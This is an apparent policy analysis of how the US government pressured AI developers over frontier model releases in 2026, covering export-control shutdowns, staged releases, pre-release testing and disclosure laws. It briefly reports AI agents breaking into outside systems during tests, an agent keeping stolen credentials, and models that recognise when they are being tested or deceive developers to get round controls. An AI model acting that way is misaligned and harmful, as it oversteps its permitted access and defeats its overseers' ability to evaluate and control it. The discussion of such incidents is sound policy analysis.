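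Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters need no such review, but this covers only one of the two powers Lutnick had cited. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

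No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, among other laws, and asked the judge to vacate it. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). Anthropic negotiated and does not seem to have sued over the directive. Judge Lin's August ruling concerned the Pentagon's separate designation under different laws (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

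### Since July

No further such letter to an AI developer had become public by early December. The department could have sent one privately, but a shutdown as large as June's would be hard to hide. Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

The remote access rule that BIS issued in November covers advanced chips, not models. It requires a licence to supply certain chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also removed the Biden administration's listing for AI model weights, which the Trump administration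 had not been enforcing.

This rule is on more familiar legal ground than the June letter because it attaches conditions to a physical product, whereas a model that runs on American servers involves no shipment. Because the old listing is gone, developers still have no published threshold for when a model needs a licence. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could publish one in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know what concerned the government.

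### A blunt instrument

A licence requirement can stop a company from supplying a model, but it can't compel the company to explain how the model works or what it has done. Officials got information from Anthropic by bargaining over when to lift the controls. Such bargaining works best when the company has a popular product to lose. A licence requirement could also disrupt work on an unreleased model, because the developer's foreign employees would need licences to use it, but officials would first have to know that the model existed.

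The June letter also harmed people the government did not mean to harm. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose Mythos 5. The Glasswing partners that had just received it for defensive work lost it too. Customers in allied countries learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Ball told Axios that this undermined the administration's programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Anyone could still use Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could do everything described in the Amazon report.

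The department could avoid some of this damage by exempting named users from the start, rather than two weeks later as it did for Mythos 5. It can't easily remove the legal doubt without new legislation or a court ruling in its favour. But even a developer that expects to win in court would have to comply until a judge ruled, or risk criminal penalties, and a few weeks off the market could hurt it more than the concessions the government wanted.

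## Why companies comply with requests that are not orders

Two weeks after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a Commerce Department order, OpenAI held back its best model because officials asked it to, though the company publicly objected to the arrangement.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect officials to approve each customer.

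On Wednesday 24 June Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, the national cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios's source said the offices had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

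OpenAI's own tests gave officials some support. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on an exploit-writing benchmark while using about a third as many output tokens. But Sol stayed below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's risk framework. In tests on Firefox and Chromium (the open-source base of Google Chrome), it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

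OpenAI opened the limited preview to about 20 companies on Friday 26 June. Altman posted that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. The company wrote that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", saying the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI described the preview as the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

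CAISI kept testing the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given its go-ahead, and Axios reported this on 8 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The changes may have been serious repairs to the safeguards or minor adjustments, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model any safer.

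### Known to the government or approved by it

In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the first customers' participation had been "shared with the government". Altman was blunter in a staff memo quoted by The Information, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's description of the procedure was that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

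These accounts are consistent if OpenAI proposed the customers and supplied only those that officials accepted. "Approved" is therefore the better word, although the approval had no legal force that anyone has identified.

The White House rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". But Smillie reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI did not legally need permission but still waited until it had the government's approval.

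### The pressure on Meta

That same week, officials were also trying to get Meta to agree to government testing. The *New York Times*, citing four people familiar with the request, reported on 23 June that officials had emailed the company to ask it to submit its models for voluntary review. Meta was the only major American developer without such an agreement, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The company replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Quartz (2026) reported that a Commerce Department spokesman would confirm only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

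Meta has not explained why it took longer than the others. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) suggests that a company spending so heavily on AI would want to keep its newest designs secret, and notes that the rules for using test results were only weeks old. Meta had also just changed how it released its best models. CAISI could download and test Meta's older Llama models without asking, but Muse Spark, launched in April, was closed.

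The request to Meta was milder than the one to OpenAI because it did not ask the company to delay a product. But after what had happened to Anthropic, The Next Web saw it as the milder end of a range that now included harsher measures. Meta was also the last holdout, which left it more exposed than if several companies had still been holding out. It is unclear whether Meta eventually signed.

### What companies gain by agreeing

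The most obvious reason to comply is fear of a shutdown. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline when OpenAI agreed to the preview, so nobody had to explain what the Commerce Department could do. But fear cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models were shut down. Fear better explains why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval, which it had not expected and did not like.

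OpenAI also had government business to protect. It had won classified work from the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its place there, and the Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI drew a lesson from both that and the shutdown. This is plausible, though OpenAI's announcement does not give it as a reason.

A company that cooperates early can also help write the rules. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that by 2 July officials were negotiating with developers over voluntary standards for benchmarks, release timetables and access at home and abroad. Altman expected the review of OpenAI's next model to be "much smoother". Some smaller labs fear that customers will come to prefer models that officials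 have examined, which would also benefit the companies that went first.

Plans to sell shares could make a company more cautious, because it has to warn investors about serious risks, such as a dispute that could take its main product off the market. There is little evidence that this influenced OpenAI. Altman said in July that he didn't know whether the company would go public this year.

Companies may also hope that cooperation will persuade Congress not to regulate them. If so, the GPT-5.6 preview partly backfired. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, responded by complaining that appointees were deciding who got the model, with "No law. No process. No oversight," according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

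### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how likely a shutdown has to be before complying makes sense. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe what OpenAI believed.

Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model. Complying delays the release by 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6. Refusing loses no time if officials let the matter drop, but there is some chance, p, that they shut the model off for 18 days. The expected loss from refusing is therefore 18p days. If every lost day does the developer equal harm, complying is better when 18p is more than 13, so p has to exceed 13/18, or about 72%.

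A day of shutdown probably costs more than a day of delay, because customers have already built a released model into their products, whereas few people depend on an unreleased one. If a day of shutdown costs three times as much, the expected cost of refusing is 54p and the threshold falls to 13/54, or 24%.

The 13 days are the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, and the 18 days run from Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June to the end of the licence requirement on 30 June. Fable 5's customers lost access for 19 days, and using that figure instead of 18 would lower both thresholds slightly.

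The bigger problem is that nobody knew these numbers at the time. When OpenAI agreed to the preview, Anthropic's models had been off for about two weeks with no end date. A developer that feared a two-month shutdown would have complied at much lower odds:

| Expected length of shutdown | Threshold if a shutdown day costs the same as a delay day | Threshold if it costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
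| 18 days | 72% | 24% |
| 19 days | 68% | 23% |
| 60 days | 22% | 7% |

The calculation also assumes that complying removes the risk of a shutdown. Anthropic had reportedly told officials its launch date several times, and it still lost both models. If cooperation only cuts the chance of an 18-day shutdown from 40% to 20%, the reduction of 20 percentage points is below the 24% threshold, so refusing would still be cheaper.

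It leaves out some disadvantages of complying. Fable 5 was off the market until 1 July, so an open launch on 26 June would have given OpenAI several days without competition from Anthropic's best public model. Agreeing once may also encourage officials to ask again, so the 13-day delay might not be the only one.

A company can reasonably comply even if it thinks a shutdown is unlikely. Officials can instead punish a refusal by withholding contracts. A delay may also hurt the company less than it seems to, because about 20 companies were using GPT-5.6 during the preview, and the extra testing could have exposed a flaw before the public found it.

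### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. It says no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Adam Conner wrote both the think tank's article and an October article for Lawfare with "de facto" licensing in its title, so the two should count as one person's opinion.

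Several people with different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, calls it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who thinks the government is stretching existing legal powers into "backdoor" licensing.

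The Center for American Progress, one of these critics, accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that their action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. But it objects to secret decisions by an administration with a record of punishing its opponents. It gives the hypothetical example of officials holding back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

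A comparison with an ordinary licence supports part of the critics' case:

| | A typical licence | The GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A statute | A request |
| Standard to meet | Published | Unpublished |
| Time limit for a decision | Often set in advance | None announced |
| If officials say no | The applicant can usually appeal | There is no formal decision to appeal |
| If the company goes ahead anyway | A penalty set by law | No set penalty, but the Commerce Department had just shut off a rival's models |

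Unlike a licence applicant, OpenAI could legally have launched without permission. But it had none of the protections that applicants usually have against an arbitrary or slow decision.

Informal pressure can be illegal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing someone's speech. Judges consider, among other things, whether the official has power over the company and whether the company took the request as a threat. The Commerce Department had such power and had just used it. But nobody has published an explicit threat to OpenAI, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

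Someone would also have to sue, and a company that can release its model within two weeks has little reason to spend years in court over the delay. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Ball called for test cases on whether the First Amendment protects frontier AI and asked who outside the labs would have standing to bring them.

### The reply, and the releases since July

Defenders of the administration can point out that officials have not formally forbidden any release under the review. The only delay they are publicly known to have requested was well under the 30 days that the June order allows for government access. Officials also had good reason to worry. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, which began two days after the public launch.

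That break-in is stronger evidence that the risks were real than that the delay helped. OpenAI had internal warnings on 27 June and 4 July, while officials were examining GPT-5.6, but there is no public sign that officials heard about either before the go-ahead. OpenAI's staff had not yet understood the warnings, so they may have had little to tell officials.

Meta's release of Muse Spark 1.1 partly tests whether companies need permission. Meta released the model on 9 July, the same day as GPT-5.6 and about two weeks after saying it hoped to sign a testing agreement. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the company could not rule out a "high" level of cyber risk before it added safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Its governance section describes Meta's own procedures and an early release to a few outside users, but does not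 mention a government review. Meta faced no public penalty after the release.

This is limited evidence against the licensing argument, because Muse Spark 1.1 was much less capable of hacking than the models that had alarmed officials. It scored 0.8 on ExploitGym, which tests exploit writing, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 14.8. On CyScenarioBench, another cyberattack benchmark, the scores were 0.5 and 26.0. Officials who were worried about "Mythos-like" models therefore had little reason to stop it. The model was still not harmless. Nolan reported that in August Meta disclosed that it had broken into another company's systems during a test, after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access.

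Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). His remark was about Meta's own decisions, so it does not show whether officials had examined the model before its release.

The autumn releases of stronger models would be a better test, but they are harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all launched new cyber-capable models between September and November, and no government request to delay any of them has become public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but attributed the decision to its own safety tests. The launch dates fit two explanations. The pressure may have eased once companies and officials had an agreed procedure, or the companies may now allow time for a review before they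 announce a date, so that any delay is no longer visible.

No developer is known to have released a highly capable model over officials' objections. Such a release would be a clearer test. If the developer faced no consequences, the review would look voluntary in practice as well as in law. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, because officials controlled who got the model and the company waited for their agreement. There is weaker evidence that this has become a general system, especially for developers whose models are some way behind the best.

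### The companies' leverage

Companies that comply still have bargaining power. Officials needed OpenAI's help to understand GPT-5.6, so the company's experts stayed in Washington. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), though he had reason to be polite about the people testing his model. Even very good testers start out knowing less about a model than the people who trained it. A developer that felt badly treated could stop offering early previews and send fewer experts, and officials would then learn about its models later and less thoroughly.

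The government also wants to use the models. By June the Pentagon had already barred Anthropic from much of its work, so another dispute, this time with OpenAI, would have left it with fewer good suppliers. OpenAI therefore has more protection than a small developer whose products no agency needs.

Foreign competition also strengthens the companies' position. While an American company waits to release a model, Chinese developers can keep improving theirs and giving them away. The August framework does not seem to cover the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, as Nolan points out, worry Washington most. An American company can therefore argue that a long review slows only American developers. That argument carries weight with an administration that wants to lead the world in AI, and a similar argument probably helped to cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30.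 It is less convincing against a 13-day delay, since the best Chinese models were reportedly months behind.

The White House may also have made the next refusal slightly easier, because a developer that does not want to wait can now quote an official saying that the timing is entirely up to the company. The Commerce Department could still send the developer a letter, but the administration would then have to explain why export controls applied to a decision it had publicly left to companies.

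## What the voluntary system does not reach

When White House officials presented the August framework to developers on 4 August 2026, they said it would not apply to open-weight models. The best of these models come from China, where developers have little reason to send the NSA anything before release.

### The exemption for open models

Three people familiar with the policy described the exemption to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth".

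Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* gives the administration's reasons for favouring open models. They can cost less, they help academic research, and a company or government can use one without sending sensitive information to its developer. The White House also hopes American open models will become global standards, and Chinese developers are already offering capable open models at low prices. A review of up to 30 days could delay the American models meant to compete with them.

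A review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. CAISI can download and test the model, but it may get the weights on the same day as attackers.

Within days, the White House seemed ready to change its position. WIRED reported that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), puts that level at Anthropic's Mythos-class models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and says an official expected the change in the coming months.

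Officials worried about a double standard in which only closed models could get the government's apparent approval. Businesses might then avoid open models even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to build them. Some of these officials also thought a month of testing could hold back development. No change to the exemption seems to have become public since.

Even a revised framework would cover only American developers, and a Chinese open model has now arguably reached the level that officials named in August.

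### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AISI compares open models with older closed ones and works out how much earlier the closed model of similar ability came out. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held". The individual comparisons were:

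| Open model | Closed model of similar ability | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three new simulated networks | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

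AISI trusts its results on the short tasks more than those on the simulated networks because it has many more short tasks. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance in July, so it probably overestimated the gap slightly. Mythos 5 was the best closed model of June, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest range.

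The result also depends on what one measures. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in the days after it went on sale on 16 July. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 16. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, so by that measure Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. The average is a better guide to what a model does reliably, but an attacker who can afford ten attempts may need only one success.

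Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20. An open model can therefore be close to the frontier in one kind of hacking and far behind in another.

Safeguards made little difference in any of these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any tasks. Each of its successful attacks cost about $42 to run, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

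### What a few months are worth

Restricting a closed model gives defenders a head start that lasts, at most, until anyone can download a similar model. They need much of that time to fix the flaws they find. For a serious flaw that a Glasswing partner finds on the day it gets a new model, Anthropic's 90-day deadline and the 30 days it then allows for installing the patch add up to about four months. If open models are four months behind, an equally capable open model arrives just as the flaw stops being useful to attackers. If they are seven months behind, defenders have three months to spare.

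Anthropic's deadline for the most serious flaws drops to 30 days in January. That would leave two to five months to spare if maintainers could keep up, but so far they mostly have not. A defender who finds a flaw in the third month also has much less time than one who finds it on the first day.

The government's own review uses up part of a closed model's head start, because open developers keep working while officials examine the model. Holding it back from other partners for the full 30 days would cut a four-month head start to three months. Agencies could make up for this by using the month to look for flaws themselves. The delay would also shorten the head start by less if open developers were learning from the closed model's answers, because they would have to wait for it too.

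These estimates are for attackers who need the best model available, and many don't. The NCSC's November report attributed the autumn's rise in attacks partly to cheap open models paired with automated hacking tools. The rise began two months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the attackers using open models were probably using weaker ones. They were also exploiting familiar kinds of weakness. The best open model's four-month lag therefore does little to protect a hospital with an unpatched server.

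Restricting closed models is still worthwhile, because a few months is enough to fix some of the most important software. The exemption probably does little harm to security for now, since the open models closest to the frontier would be outside an American voluntary review anyway. It will matter more if Cairncross succeeds in making American open models competitive.

### The testing centre's budget and independence

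CAISI, now CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, now runs it as well. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News.

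Most of the money probably has to go on staff. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on AISI's Zero Energy range cost roughly $2,000 in total at the median price, which even a small agency can afford. But designing a range like that and working out what a model did on it takes specialists, and the labs want to hire them too. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40.

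The centre does a lot with its resources, but it relies on others for some of its tools. The two tests it described in detail for Kimi K3 were AISI's network and a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It would also need more staff to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, because the remedies involve slow work on transcripts. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

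The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had described a more formal plan. Three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce Department official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months before, which would have been about April.

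If so, they were already helping to manage it in June, when their two offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and CAISI kept testing the model while OpenAI waited. One advantage of this arrangement is that testers who can reach the White House quickly are more likely to get a response when they find a dangerous model. Some people quoted by the Associated Press also thought the centre might gain prominence and money.

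The disadvantage is that the same officials may want a particular answer. An official who has delayed a popular product would be embarrassed if the testers found no problem with it, and one promoting American AI abroad would not welcome a report that an American model was unsafe. Critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or toned down. Nobody has publicly shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing it because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped appearing.

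The NSA reportedly has more of the necessary expertise, but it publishes even less about its tests.

### No duty to take part

A developer that takes part in the review this spring can decline in the autumn. It can also keep taking part but give officials less, for example by offering only a few days of access or leaving the safeguards on. It does not have to show officials a stronger model that it keeps for internal use. The June order sets no penalty for any of this, and the unpublished framework is not known to set one.

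The framework's criteria are vague, so a developer may also decide that its model doesn't qualify. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that people familiar with the framework expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Meta's models were well behind on hacking tests in July, so leaving them out would be reasonable for now. This will become a problem when a company's next model is much better at hacking, because the company will know before anyone else does.

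Executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if somebody raised safety concerns afterwards. No developer is known to have withdrawn from a CAISI agreement. For now, fear of the government's other powers seems to keep companies participating, as a penalty would. That fear will have less effect on a company with no federal contracts, or under an administration less willing to use those powers.

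### How companies kept earlier promises

Companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

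*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is worrying because the voluntary system depends on closed models staying closed.

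A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may have guarded its weights well without disclosing how, and there are good reasons not to describe defences in detail. But a government relying on such a promise could not have known from public information whether the company had kept it.

At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major lab to have given Britain's AI safety institute anything close to pre-release access. But by the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

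At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by February 2025 they would publish policies for managing severe risks. METR later counted 12 published policies from the 20 companies that had signed by then. Anyone could see whether a company had published a policy, which probably encouraged companies to do so, but it was harder to tell whether they followed their policies.

All of this happened before Mythos Preview, when models were less dangerous and officials had not yet taken one off the market. Labs gave the government much more access in 2026 than in 2023, so the older record is probably too pessimistic a guide to testing. It is a better guide to promises about a company's internal affairs, which outsiders still can't easily check.

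### The September accord

The newest promises are mostly about internal affairs. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

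The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

| Layer | What it should do | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber risks, and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways | The company |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls and monitoring work and that staff fix problems | A committee of the board |
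| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The same committee |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | The rest of the board, presumably |

On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work about a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against. The December deadline will at least make it harder for a company without an auditor to claim later that it has complied.

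These controls could have helped in the summer. A team whose job was to check that people acted on alerts might have questioned the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the test continue on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An outside auditor would more likely have found the weakness afterwards and reported it to the board committee.

But nobody in that chain would have had to call the FBI or CAISI. As Mascellino describes it, the accord does not give the government access to a model, and the auditors report to the company's directors. The accord treats hacking ability as a risk for the company to manage. An official who wanted to know whether an unreleased model could break into a defended network would learn this through the accord only if the company chose to share the results. The accord also does not address who may use a cyber-capable model or how long everyone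 else should wait.

The accord covers Nvidia, although the August framework exempts the company's open-weight models. Under the accord, Nvidia should have controls while it trains a frontier model and an auditor to check those controls. Nvidia cannot monitor how people use the weights after downloading them.

The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they do.

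### The defence of voluntary arrangements

Cairncross mainly argues that the technology moves too fast for regulation. He told the Black Hat audience that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. He wants a flexible structure that lets the government and the companies exchange information and respond quickly when something goes wrong.

The 48-hour figure is an exaggeration, but the problem is real. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held and Congress took 18 months to pass a law, models would be completing tasks about 14 times as long by the time it passed, and a threshold written at the start would look badly out of date. The agencies, by contrast, finished the August framework in 60 days.

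This is a good argument against writing a specific hacking score into law. It is a weaker argument against a simple duty to tell the government when a model has broken into somebody's network, because that duty would make as much sense in two years as it does now.

The voluntary system also encourages candour. A company facing a fine for each incident might search its records less thoroughly than Anthropic did in July, or let its lawyers decide what to write down. Engineers from the labs have also worked beside government testers and answered their questions, which is hard to require by law. The companies still choose how much to share, but officials might well learn less from a hostile company that did exactly what a reporting rule required than from a friendly one under no such rule.

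The open-weight exemption is a good test of the claim that voluntary arrangements adapt quickly. Officials heard the objections and within about a week told WIRED that they expected to include open models, which is faster than Congress could have moved. But nothing obliged them to follow through, and the exemption still seems to be in place four months after they announced it.

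## Laws and proposals that would make disclosure compulsory

Some developers already have a legal duty to disclose. California and the European Union had disclosure rules in force during the hacking incidents of summer 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Britain has no such rules. Congress is considering two main bills, both introduced on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act would require reports and outside audits, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their models down.

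| | What the developer discloses | To whom | When | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents, risks from internal use | The public and the state emergency services office | Model reports by release, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The public and a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
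| EU AI Act | Technical documents, test results, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Incidents "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, or recall the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in California, plus audit reports | The public and the Commerce Department | Model reports by release, incidents within 72 hours | $1 million a day for each violation | Yes, in an emergency |
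| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents | The federal government | After an incident | $20 million per violation | It could order a shutdown or slowdown |
| Britain | Whatever the developer agrees to | The AI Security Institute (AISI) | By agreement | None | No |

### California, New York and the EU

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, information that a system card might never contain.

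New York's law is similar. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. This fits the finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

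The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to test the model, reduce its risks and protect its weights. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and order a company to withdraw it. The developer's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, nearly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

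A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that requirement probably did not apply. Another part of the law covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if they materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. California could have argued, with difficulty, that this part applied.

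The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is a better fit. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so its report would have been due by about 25 July. OpenAI had already disclosed the breach publicly by then, so the code would not have produced an earlier warning.

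### The Defense Production Act

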